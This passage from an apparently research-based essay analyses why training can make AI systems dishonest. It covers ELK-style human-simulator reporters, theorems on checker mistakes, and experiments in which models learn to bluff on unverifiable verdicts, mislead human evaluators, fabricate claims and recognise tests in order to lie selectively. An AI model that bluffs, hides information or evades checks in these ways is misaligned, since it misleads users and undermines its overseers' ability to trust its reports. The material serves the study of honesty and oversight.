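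A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator repeats a person's reasoning for each question. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them just to look up an answer, while the simulator's work depends on how people reason and doesn't grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues considered the penalty their most hopeful approach, since developers might find training questions hard enough that simulating a person takes a lot of computation. The questions would have to be hard for people but not for the predictor. An encrypted message would not work, because neither reporter could read it.

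*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that rely on what the predictor computes last. The predictor may represent the theft well before it represents the final footage. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor represents the theft, but the simulator must wait to see whether the footage will contain a clue, such as a tear in a false screen.

The breaker replies by describing a very careful robber, who rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either what is true or what people will believe is faster than the translator, and it answers that the diamond is safe.

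### What the prizes brought in

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Its *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

Several entrants wanted to reward reporters for giving varied answers. A real vault and a hacked one can produce identical footage, so a human simulator gives the same answer for both, while a direct translator distinguishes them. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a *random seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices. This reporter identifies the worlds a person would consider possible given the footage, then uses the seed to choose one. If the camera can't see the guard, the reporter may place him in the corridor in one case and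 behind a pillar in the other. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, but developers can't learn from the variation whether someone has stolen the diamond.

A reward for *useful* variation is harder to exploit. The developers could give the reporter's answers to a second AI system and reward the reporter if they helped that system with a task such as predicting future footage. The reporter could then hide information in its choice of words. If the developers prevented this, it could still encode information in answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the Moon. The Alignment Research Center thought this counterexample assumed more about what reporters could do, and awarded prizes to proposals that only this kind of counterexample could defeat.

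Another proposal would penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts a false screen in front of the camera in each of ten thefts, each time twice as fast as the last. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator answers much the same way about the ninth and tenth thefts, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is gone after the ninth and safe after the tenth. To penalise this jump, a developer must know that the two situations are nearly the same, and similar internal states in the predictor don't guarantee that. If the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, adding the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly but changes the situation completely, so honest answers would jump too.

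Many machine learning researchers hope that if a system becomes honest early, small updates will be enough to keep it honest through later training. Some proposals turned this hope into a method in which developers train a series of increasingly capable predictors and update the reporter a little for each one. The method runs into difficulty if a predictor develops a second, very different way of modeling the world. Translating it would require a whole new set of rules, and it might be easier to add a human simulator for that part. The resulting reporter would translate some of the information in the predictor and simulate a person for the rest. Its honesty on a given question would depend on how the system represented the answer internally, which a checker could not tell from the question.

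Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating. Someone who thinks this is false of real systems can accept all the counterexamples and still expect a basic complexity penalty to work. The Center was also unsure of its reply to a proposal to compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. The proposal would fail if a compression procedure could simulate a person with little computation, and the Center did not know whether that was feasible. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

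### Two theorems about feedback

Statisticians and economists have methods that reward honesty. A suitable scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating her real probabilities. In a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that these methods work by rewarding people in the same situation where they make the report. But a trained system has to keep answering honestly after training, when nobody scores its answers.

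In their paper, they ask when training can produce such a system. They treat an AI system as a rule that selects a policy for each situation it might encounter, and call the system *robustly capable* if the policy it selects always earns the highest expected reward in that situation. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather using measurements from one station, but its reward depends on readings from another. The system learns that the first station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A robustly capable system stops repeating that reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

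An honest answer, as defined earlier, is the system's best guess. Friedl and colleagues call a system honest only if it gives its best guess to every question in every situation, so one exception makes it dishonest. They call a system that always gives the checker's best guess an *evaluation simulator*. The term applies to any checker, including another program.

The first result, Theorem 5.1, concerns mistakes the checker makes in training. In the code-labelling example, the system earns a reward of 1 if its label matches the engineers' and 0 otherwise. Suppose some training programs contain a timing bug that the engineers usually miss. The system is 95% sure that one of these programs is incorrect, and 90% sure that the engineers will label it correct. Answering "correct" earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for "incorrect". A robustly capable system therefore answers "correct"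 against its best guess, which makes it dishonest.

The theorem applies only to *learnable* mistakes, meaning that for some question the system's best guess about the checker's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineers mislabelled a random 5% of programs, or missed the timing bug only a third of the time, the true label would still be the most likely verdict, so honest answers would score best. The mistakes have to be frequent enough, on a kind of question the system can recognise, that a false answer is more likely to match the checker's verdict.

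How much this proves about new programs depends on what "capable" means. A system that earned the engineers' approval in every possible situation would have to imitate them everywhere. If the system only has to be optimal in training, the proof shows that it will repeat the mistakes that earned it approval there, but it could still report its own view on programs unlike any it saw in training.

The proof of Theorem 5.2, the earlier result about a checker that is faultless in training, compares two reward rules. The first rewards the most probable answer about the program, and the second rewards matching the engineers. In training the engineers are always right, so both rules reward the same answers and the same policies are optimal under both. But if a program outside training has a flaw too subtle for the engineers to see, the first rule rewards "incorrect" and the second rewards "correct".

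A system that aims to match the engineers' conclusions everywhere is therefore optimal in training but wrong about this program. If the training method could produce any system that is optimal in training, it could produce this one. The proof uses a more general result: when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, such a method may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal.

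### From "may" to "how likely"

The second theorem shows only that a simulator is possible, and the same reasoning applies to almost any skill. A developer who trains a system on sums below a million can't be certain that it will add correctly above a million, since a system that adds correctly only below a million would score just as well. Few people would worry much about this, because nothing about addition makes such a cutoff natural to learn. The human simulator is a more serious possibility because it follows a simple rule that training rewards.

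The assumption that the training method is *indifferent* between optimal systems is also weaker than it sounds. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. A method that always produced honest systems would still count as indifferent if the developers didn't know that it did. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, developers need a method that favours honesty, and they need to know that it does. They could get evidence from experiments, such as one Christiano proposed to test whether honesty learned on easy questions carries over to harder ones.

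Simplicity arguments can't settle the matter without such evidence. If training strictly favoured short descriptions, a difference of ten bits between the two reporters would make the shorter one about 1,000 times likelier. A developer who knew which was shorter could then be almost certain which one training would produce, and the odds of five to two used earlier would mostly reflect doubt about which is shorter. Neural network training probably doesn't follow such a strict rule, so even a reliable count of bits would be imperfect evidence.

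Worst-case analysis doesn't supply a probability either. The careful robber counterexample shows that a particular penalty could fail, but not how often a real predictor would work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. A developer choosing between two methods today would want to know which fails less often, and she can't learn that from a procedure that rejects both for a single conceivable failure. She can still use its counterexamples as a list of failures to look for.

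Both theorems concern training that scores only behaviour, so they don't rule out methods that look inside a system. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered can distinguish two reporters that behave identically in training, for instance by how long they take to compute an answer. Friedl and colleagues suggest also basing feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings. If a checker could read a system's beliefs directly, it could reward honesty without knowing the truth. The counterexamples above apply to some methods that look inside a system, but neither paper proves that all such methods must fail.

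Friedl and colleagues also make simplifying assumptions, so the real problem could be harder than the one they analyze. They assume that the system and its checker divide the world into the same variables, so every question has a counterpart in the system's own terms. Christiano and colleagues regard translating questions into those terms as a central difficulty. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the system's answers affect its reward only directly, not by changing anything else that affects it. That fits a system that labels programs for engineers, but not a vault whose next action depends on what the reporter says.

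The theorem about learnable mistakes has more direct consequences for current training than the other theorem, because it doesn't assume that the method is indifferent. Wherever checkers predictably approve a false answer, the reward favours giving it. A bias towards honesty can offset this for a while, as the translator's 1,000-bit advantage did, but the incentive grows with every such label.

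## How training can reward bluffing on claims the checker cannot test

The theorem about learnable mistakes covers checkers who predictably approve some false answers. A checker who can't test a kind of answer has to give every answer of that kind the same score, true or false. If that score is higher than the model would get for other answers, training teaches the model to give such answers more often, even if nobody plans a deception. A false answer of this kind is a *bluff*, rewarded only because the checker can't show that it is wrong.

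### The price of a verdict that nobody checks

In the bug-finding task described earlier, Bottman and Oblomkov give a model a reward of b for answering "correct" and r for answering "buggy" with a certificate, their term for an input on which the function fails. A program accepts the certificate if the function and a reference solution give different results on it.

| The function is | "Correct" | "Buggy", valid certificate | "Buggy", invalid certificate |
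|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | b | r | 0 |
| Correct | b | Cannot occur | 0 |

The experiments use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, eight in this case, and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

Let p be the share of the model's certificates that the checker accepts. On a buggy function, a bluff earns b every time, and an attempt to prove the bug earns pr on average. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the group's average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting it gives

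advantage of a bluff = ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

average advantage of an attempt = (k/n) × (pr − b)

In any group that contains both an attempt and a bluff, training favours the attempt if pr > b and the bluff if pr < b. The baseline condition for honesty to survive is therefore pr/b > 1.

One of the models, a code-specialised model with three billion parameters, started with p = 0.735. If r = b = 1, a bluff gets a reward of 1 and an attempt gets 0.735 on average. In a group with four of each, the average reward is about 0.87, so each bluff scores 0.13 above it and attempts score 0.13 below it on average. Attempts do better than bluffs only if r exceeds b/0.735, or about 1.36b. A developer who rewarded the two verdicts equally because it seemed fair would be training the model to bluff, even though it can prove nearly three-quarters of the bugs it tries to prove.

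### The pull of the correct programs

On a correct program, "correct" earns b and "buggy" earns nothing, so training on the correct half of the programs pushes the model towards "correct". The model doesn't keep its verdicts on different programs separate, and some of the push carries over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for it. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

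p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × W_o/W_t

Each program's push is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model calls the program buggy. The push is largest at h = 1/2 and zero when the model always gives the same verdict. W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, and W_o is the sum over the correct ones. The success rate p̃ uses the same weights, so programs that almost always get the same verdict hardly affect it. The factor s is the share of a push from the correct programs that reaches the buggy ones.

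The buggy programs push towards "buggy" with strength W_t(p̃r − b). The correct programs push back with strength W_o × b, and the fraction s of that arrives. Honesty rises if the first exceeds s times the second, and dividing both by W_t × b gives the condition. (On tasks where the right answer in the other class earns something other than b, κ also contains the ratio of the two payments.)

For the code-specialised model, p̃ was 0.67 and 1 + κ was between 1.9 and 2.0 before training, so r would have to be about 2.9b for honesty to rise from the first step. But κ shrinks as the model settles its verdicts on the correct programs. If r is between 1.36b and 2.9b, the formula predicts that the model first becomes less honest and then recovers, provided it hasn't stopped trying to prove bugs in the meantime.

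### What the training runs did

The results for this model after 100 training steps mostly follow the formula.

| pr/b | r as a multiple of b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 1.29 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 1.70 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 93% | 45% |

At 0.95 the model called every program correct by step 20 and never recovered. It offered only three to five counterexamples in its last round of sampling, so a checker who could only look for rejected certificates would have found one or two and seen the model's record become almost spotless.

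At 1.25 the model stopped reporting bugs within 30 steps and started again around step 80. In another run, the researchers removed the correct programs from the training set, which set κ to zero. Bug reporting no longer fell early in training, and at step 10 the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy. By step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

The last row of the table shows a similar overshoot. With r at four times b, the push towards "buggy" also affects correct programs and outweighs the opposite push from training on those programs. The model caught 93% of the bugs but called more than half of the correct programs buggy. A second code model, Phi-3.5-mini, similarly called 48% of correct programs buggy, up from 26% before training. Measurements before training had put the ceiling on pr/b at about 2.2 for both models, and runs at 2 stayed close to their original accuracy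 on correct programs.

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on Datalog, a small logic language, where the task is to decide whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. They gave a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, and r for answering "underivable" with a list of everything that follows, which a program can check. For the model that started at p = 0.77, honest answers fell from 99% to zero at three settings of pr/b between 0.4 and 0.8, while two runs at 1.07 ended with 94% and 96% honest answers. Across all the tasks, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly everywhere.

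Just below the threshold, whether honesty survived depended on whether the reward was tied to valid certificates. The researchers compared the checker with a lottery that ignored the certificate and gave the reward r at random, at the model's initial success rate, so both gave the same average reward at the start. At pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in four runs with the checker, but ended at 1% or less in four runs with the lottery. The checker rewarded only valid certificates, so the model got better at writing them, and p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.06. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid certificates alike, so it didn't teach the model to write better ones. Honesty survived below the threshold only when the model's skill improved faster than bluffs replaced its attempts.

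A third task used school arithmetic. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. The checker could not test whether the model really didn't know. Adding λ to every score changes no comparison, so this is equivalent to giving λ for "I don't know", 1 + λ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering scores better on average when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), a threshold the statistician C. K. Chow derived in 1970 for systems that may decline to classify an item. The model got 70.1% of problems right when it tried, so at that accuracy answering and saying "I don't know" score equally when λ = 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With a penalty four times as large, two runs ended with the model claiming ignorance on at least 99% of new problems, including all those it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

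Ten collapsed Datalog models still distinguished derivable from underivable problems internally, even though they bluffed. The researchers tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which they had fitted before training. Given one derivable and one underivable problem, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. At its original cutoff, however, it classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, as the models themselves did. Training had moved the underivable problems up the probe's scale, most of them past the cutoff, so a developer relying on that cutoff would have missed most of the bluffs.

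Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately built in the reward for bluffing, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. Every altered function fails a hidden test, and running those tests would have checked "correct" exactly. They left the tests out so that each buggy program could stand in for one that real tests would miss. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps. The code results come from a single run per setting and place the threshold only somewhere between 0.95 and 2. The formula also depends on the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which would lower the threshold to r = b for one of the Datalog models.

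### When the checker is a person in a hurry

People who rate a model's answers also reward claims they can't test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements, train a *reward model* to predict them, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects evaluators' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with known correct answers before and after the model's training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they could write and run their own tests on the programs.

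| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

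The training barely changed how often the models were correct. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first test. These programs were also harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the problem.

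Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that in the question task the reward model never received the passage, so it scored each argument by how it sounded. The language model received only the first 482 tokens, and GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The language model learned to give the same letter nearly every time. When they gave both models full passages and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared.

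They also tried the newer model with the text cut off again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the reward model's inability to see the missing text may not fully explain the original result. They repeated one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, but they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

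The forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who write that they withheld the passage because real people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned this and presented its set-up as ordinary practice.

Both sides can be right. The reward model without the passage couldn't verify claims, and it rewarded persuasive arguments whether they were true or false. With the passage, it judged correctness well enough that accuracy became the best way to raise the reward. The two sides disagree about how often real training resembles the first case, and on that question the critics' evidence weakens the original claim that standard RLHF produces the effect by default. The critics still accept that optimising for human approval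 creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an AI shopping assistant. Users could see only the price of each product, while the assistant knew some or all of its features. Training rewarded the assistant for how satisfied users were straight after the conversation. The researchers then asked about a feature the user wanted and varied what the assistant knew about it.

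| What the assistant knew about the cheapest product | Said it had the feature before RLHF | Said so after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row shows bluffing in the everyday sense, and it grew the most. But the last row grew almost as much, so the assistant wasn't only giving good news when it didn't know the answer. In both cases, the user couldn't check the claim, and training rewarded the assistant for satisfying the user.

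Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate how likely the model thought each statement was to be true. They defined a *Bullshit Index* as one minus the absolute correlation between these estimates and the model's claims. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the model's beliefs or systematically reverse them, and an index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are nearly unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. This conclusion depends on the multiple-choice answers revealing the model's beliefs, an assumption that was also a problem for the honesty tests discussed earlier.

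The same training made *paltering* more common, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. After training, paltering harmed people's purchases more than unsupported claims did, and its estimated harm to users nearly doubled. A check of each statement's truth would pass all of these sentences. The labels for these categories are unreliable because human raters hardly agreed on them, and the increases were much smaller on a second benchmark that covers 100 kinds of assistant. The table above is more reliable because it compares claims with a list of features.

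Stronger incentives can lead models to make up claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with a reward that depended only on how far they shifted a listener's belief. With training, a model with four billion parameters went from shifting a stubborn listener's belief by 0.49 to shifting it by 0.86. On test cases named after London's Old Bailey court, the number of claims it made up rose from about one per game to more than six. The reward did not check whether claims were true. Models gave stubborn listeners more false information than they gave neutral ones, which raises the separate question of whether models adjust to the person who checks them.

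### How far a better reward helps

The experiments partly support the objection that all this is bad reward design and that developers should simply reward the right things. Wen and colleagues' models misled people less when trained on real correctness, and the full passage repaired the question task. In Datalog, both verdicts can have a certificate, and a developer who can check both has no reason to reward an unchecked one. Bottman and Oblomkov also tried giving a reward of 1 for any answer with a valid certificate and 0 for anything else, and the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest.

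For code, giving no reward for "correct" doesn't work, because a correct program then earns nothing under either verdict and only "buggy" can earn a reward. The model loses nothing by calling every program buggy, and the run trained only on buggy programs suggests that it would learn to. The developer could deduct λ for a rejected counterexample, but "correct" would then become the safe choice because it avoids the deduction. As in the arithmetic task, this is equivalent to rewarding "correct" with λ. To get a model to give the unverifiable verdict when it is true, the developer has to reward that verdict, either directly or through a deduction like this one.

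Developers can still set that reward sensibly. Bottman and Oblomkov advise measuring p on the model in training, keeping pr/b above 1 with a margin but below the ceiling, and starting with a generous reward. In three runs, a Datalog model learned first from valid certificates alone, then trained for 160 steps under a harsher reward, and ended 78% to 82% honest. When the same model trained under the harsher reward from the start, it ended 20% to 47% honest. On code, the room for adjustment is small, because honesty rises from the first step only when pr/b is above about 2.1, and models begin to call correct programs incorrect at about 2.2.

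Auditing also lowers the average reward for bluffing. Suppose a stronger checker examines a share q of the "correct" verdicts, finds the flaw in a bluff with probability d, and cancels the reward when it does. A bluff then earns b(1 − qd) on average. For the model with p = 0.735, and ignoring the effect of the correct programs, equal rewards favour honesty once qd exceeds 0.265. An auditor who finds every flaw would need to examine about 27% of these verdicts, and one who misses half the flaws would need to examine about 53%. In concurrent work that Bottman and Oblomkov summarise, Li and colleagues used the direction in which training first pushed the model to predict whether an audit plan would stop it from exploiting a weak test. Their predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs.

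Audits and higher rewards both rely on somebody being able to establish the truth some of the time. Because p is only an average, the incentive on each program depends on the model's success rate for that program. With r = 2b, training pushes the model towards bluffing on any program where its certificates succeed less than half the time. If a flaw is so subtle that the model suspects it but can't produce a failing input, the success rate is zero and no r is large enough to remove the incentive to bluff. If an auditor can't find the flaw either, d = 0 and the bluff is still worth b. Training on easier programs could still make the model honest about these ones. But if the model learns to recognise the hard cases, the reward favours bluffing on them. In the arithmetic task, with a penalty somewhat above the threshold, the model claimed ignorance on 11% of the problems that it had solved at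 most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the rest.

Even the "buggy" verdict can be checked only because the experiment has a reference solution that gives the right output. An engineer testing new software often has no such solution and must then take a counterexample on trust. Correcting false confidence requires similar knowledge. Bottman and Oblomkov cite an experiment by Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in which reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline unanswerable maths problems. The researchers restored that willingness by adding such problems to the training set and rewarding refusal only on them, which required knowing which problems had no answer.

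The reply therefore holds for claims that developers could afford to check, including many they now leave unchecked to save money. If no available expert or program can settle a claim, the reward can't depend on whether it is true. Developers can give no reward for any answer to such questions, which removes the incentive to bluff but doesn't create one to be honest. Auditing the claims that can be checked deters bluffing only if the model can't tell which ones the auditor will pick.

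## Whether the system can tell which claims will be checked

A system that plans to lie only where nobody can check must judge which claims a checker might settle, and it can judge wrongly. When it mistakes a checkable claim for an uncheckable one, it may tell a lie that the checker will notice. The earlier Bayesian calculation assumed that this never happens, which is why the probability that the system is honest throughout could not rise above 5/7.

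### What mistakes about the boundary give away

Take the same three hypotheses and the same priors, but suppose that the selectively honest system mistakes 2% of checkable claims for uncheckable ones and lies on every one of them. It passes a single check with probability 0.98 and 200 checks in a row with probability 0.98^200, or about 0.018. Bayes' rule then gives

P(honest throughout | 200 clean checks) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9^200 + 0.2 × 0.98^200) ≈ 0.993

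If the system lies on only a tenth of the claims it believes to be uncheckable, it fails 0.2% of checks. It passes 200 checks in a row about 67% of the time, so passing them all raises the probability that it is honest throughout to only 79%.

| Clean checks | Never mistakes the boundary | Mistakes 2%, lies on a tenth of those | Mistakes 2%, lies on all of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.3% | 73.3% | 87.0% |
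| 200 | 71.4% | 78.9% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 71.4% | 94.9% | over 99.9% |

It takes about 2.3/(m × l) checks that find no lie to cut the odds of selective honesty to a tenth of what they were. Here m is the share of checkable claims that the system mistakes for uncheckable ones, and l is the share of claims it considers uncheckable on which it lies. If m is 2%, that is about 115 checks for a system that always lies when it considers a claim uncheckable and 1,150 for one that lies a tenth of the time.

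A system that lies rarely is harder to catch, but it also tells fewer lies. After 200 clean checks with m at 2%, the expected share of lies among uncheckable claims is 0.7% if the selectively honest system lies on all of them and 2.1% if it lies on a tenth. The expected share is highest, at 3.2%, when l is about 28%. If the system never misjudges which claims will be checked, the expected share after the same 200 checks can be as high as 28.6%.

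Nobody knows m, however, and a checker can't easily measure it without a selectively honest system to study. It also depends on what the checker asks. A system is unlikely to think that nobody can look up the capital of France, so m might be zero for a thousand such questions. The calculation also assumes that the system's mistakes about what can be checked are spread evenly over the checks, which may not be true if the record covers only a few subjects.

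### Checks the system does not expect

The checker can get more evidence from each check by choosing claims that look uncheckable. Suppose the system mistakes half of these claims for uncheckable ones and lies on a tenth of those. A selectively honest system would then answer each claim without lying with probability 0.95, and 45 such checks that found no lies would lower the odds of selective honesty as much as 1,150 ordinary ones.

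One way to keep the system from telling which claims will be checked is a random audit, in which the checker draws the claims only after the system has answered. If a successful lie gains g and an exposed one loses L, a system that weighs the two will lie only if it puts the chance of exposure below g/(g + L). If L is 99 times g, a thorough audit of 1% of claims is enough to deter lying. This only deters a system that weighs consequences. A system that lies out of habit will go on lying, though random audits will still catch some of its lies.

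The checker can also hide that it already has the answer, as Hartshorne and May did when they secretly copied the pupils' papers. Or it can be able to check more than it appears able to, for instance if a specialist asks questions like a beginner.

Hidden checks stop working if the system recognises them. Suppose the system guesses which claims are tests from a cue, such as how tidy the question is. The cue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in ordinary use and on 2 in tests, and the system treats every claim with a cue above some cutoff as a test.

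| Cutoff | Tests the system fails to recognise | Ordinary claims it treats as tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| −1 | 0.1% | 84% |

This system must also be honest on half of its ordinary claims to miss only about 2% of tests, as in the calculation above. If the evaluators make their tests more realistic, so that the curve for tests is centred on 1, the system must be honest on 84% of ordinary claims to miss only 2.3% of tests. A selectively honest system can therefore risk fewer lies as tests become more like ordinary use.

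The share of tests a model recognises is hard to interpret without knowing how often it mistakes ordinary conversations for tests. A model that takes every conversation for a test recognises all the tests, but it can't use this to decide when to lie. A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so evaluators have to compare its honesty on the tests it recognised with its honesty on the tests it didn't.

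### Passengers who could not judge the fare

People adjust their honesty to what they think the other person knows. Economists call services *credence goods* if the buyer can't judge their quality even afterwards, as with car repairs. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, studied taxi rides in Athens, where a passenger might be unable to judge the route, the fare or both.

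In his summary of the study, Balafoutas describes 348 rides on 16 routes by five undercover experimenters, who travelled in groups of three and swapped roles. In each group, one only named the destination in Greek. Another did the same but added that he didn't know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek tariff either.

| Passenger | Seems able to judge the route | Seems able to judge the fare | Detours | Overcharged |
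|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | About 5% |
| Greek, new to the city | No | Yes | About twice as long | About 5% |
| Foreigner | No | No | About twice as long | About 20% |

The drivers cheated mostly where the passenger seemed unable to notice, which they had to judge from little more than a sentence or two. Passengers who didn't know the city got longer routes, but only the foreigners were much more likely to get a false bill.

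*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, describes the design in more detail and covers the first 174 rides. Each experimenter carried a hidden satellite logger that recorded the taxi's position and speed every second. The daytime fare was €1.16 plus €0.66 per kilometre, or €0.1775 per minute at low speeds, so the researchers could calculate the correct fare for each ride. On a daytime ride of 12.9 km, the average for those first rides, the correct fare is about €9.70 if the taxi never slows down. A driver who used the night rate of €1.16 per kilometre would charge about €16.10. A foreigner might well pay this and believe the driver had been honest.

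The researchers found the fraud because the logger let seemingly ignorant passengers check the ride more closely than a driver would expect. A survey of real tourists would have missed much of it. The three experimenters in a group set off from the same place a minute or two apart, so traffic and the type of driver at the stand probably don't explain the differences. But each experimenter rode with a different driver, so the study doesn't show that any one driver was honest with locals and cheated foreigners. Most drivers took the right route and charged the right fare whoever the passenger was, just as most participants in the die-rolling experiments claimed much less than they could have.

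The same pattern would be harder to interpret in medicine. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may have exploited patients who couldn't judge the advice, but they may also have been overcautious, or doctors may avoid surgery. Balafoutas suggests that patients mention a doctor in the family, even an invented one, and that taxi passengers use a navigation system. These tricks work by making the seller overestimate how well the buyer can check, so they protect the buyer only as long as the seller believes them.

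### Trust built up and spent

A liar can also wait for the right moment, whether or not the lie will be discovered. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In his model, people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. They benefit from doing this while future trust is worth more to them than the gain from a lie. Sobel also describes when they benefit more from using their reputation to deceive.

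*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) illustrates the idea with a story from the Second World War. German counter-intelligence captured several radio cells of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used their transmitters to send Moscow accurate and even important information. Ettinger and Jehiel guess that the Germans wanted to keep Moscow's trust so they could mislead it at a key moment. The plan failed because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, managed to warn Moscow.

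They turned this into a game with twenty periods. In each, a sender learns whether a hidden state is 0 or 1 and reports it, truthfully or not. A receiver then picks a number a between 0 and 1 and earns 1 − (a − state)², so he does best by choosing the probability he assigns to state 1. He then learns the state. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a machine that always tells the truth. The rest are people who earn (a − state)², so they want the receiver to be as wrong as possible.

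The receiver assigns probability d to the message being false and sets his number at distance d from the message. A lie therefore earns the sender (1 − d)² times the weight of the period, and the truth earns her d² times the weight. One lie reveals what kind of sender she is, so the receiver chooses 1/2 in every later period, and she earns a quarter of each period's weight.

Suppose that every human sender told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, the key one. A receiver who knew this would learn nothing from four true messages, because machines would send them too, and would still think the fifth message was false with probability 0.8. The lie would earn only 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, while the truth would earn 5 × 0.8² = 3.2. So if receivers reason perfectly, the human senders can't all wait for the key period. In equilibrium some of them lie earlier, which makes a clean record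 informative. They choose the period of their first lie at random, with probabilities that make every choice equally good for them.

A less careful receiver might assume that human senders lie half the time in every period. After four true messages, he would put the probability that the sender is a machine at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^4) = 0.8, and the probability that the next message is false at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A lie in the fifth period would then earn 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 out of a possible 5. This receiver wrongly treats every liar as careless, so he takes a clean record as strong evidence of honesty.

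In the lab, about 27% of senders told the truth up to the key period and then lied in it, so they outnumbered the machines. Receivers trusted them too much, and these senders earned more than those who timed their lies differently. Ettinger and Jehiel could explain most of their results by assuming that three-quarters of the participants reasoned in the less careful way. That assumption didn't explain why only 5% of senders used the tactic in a variant where the game ended straight after the key period.

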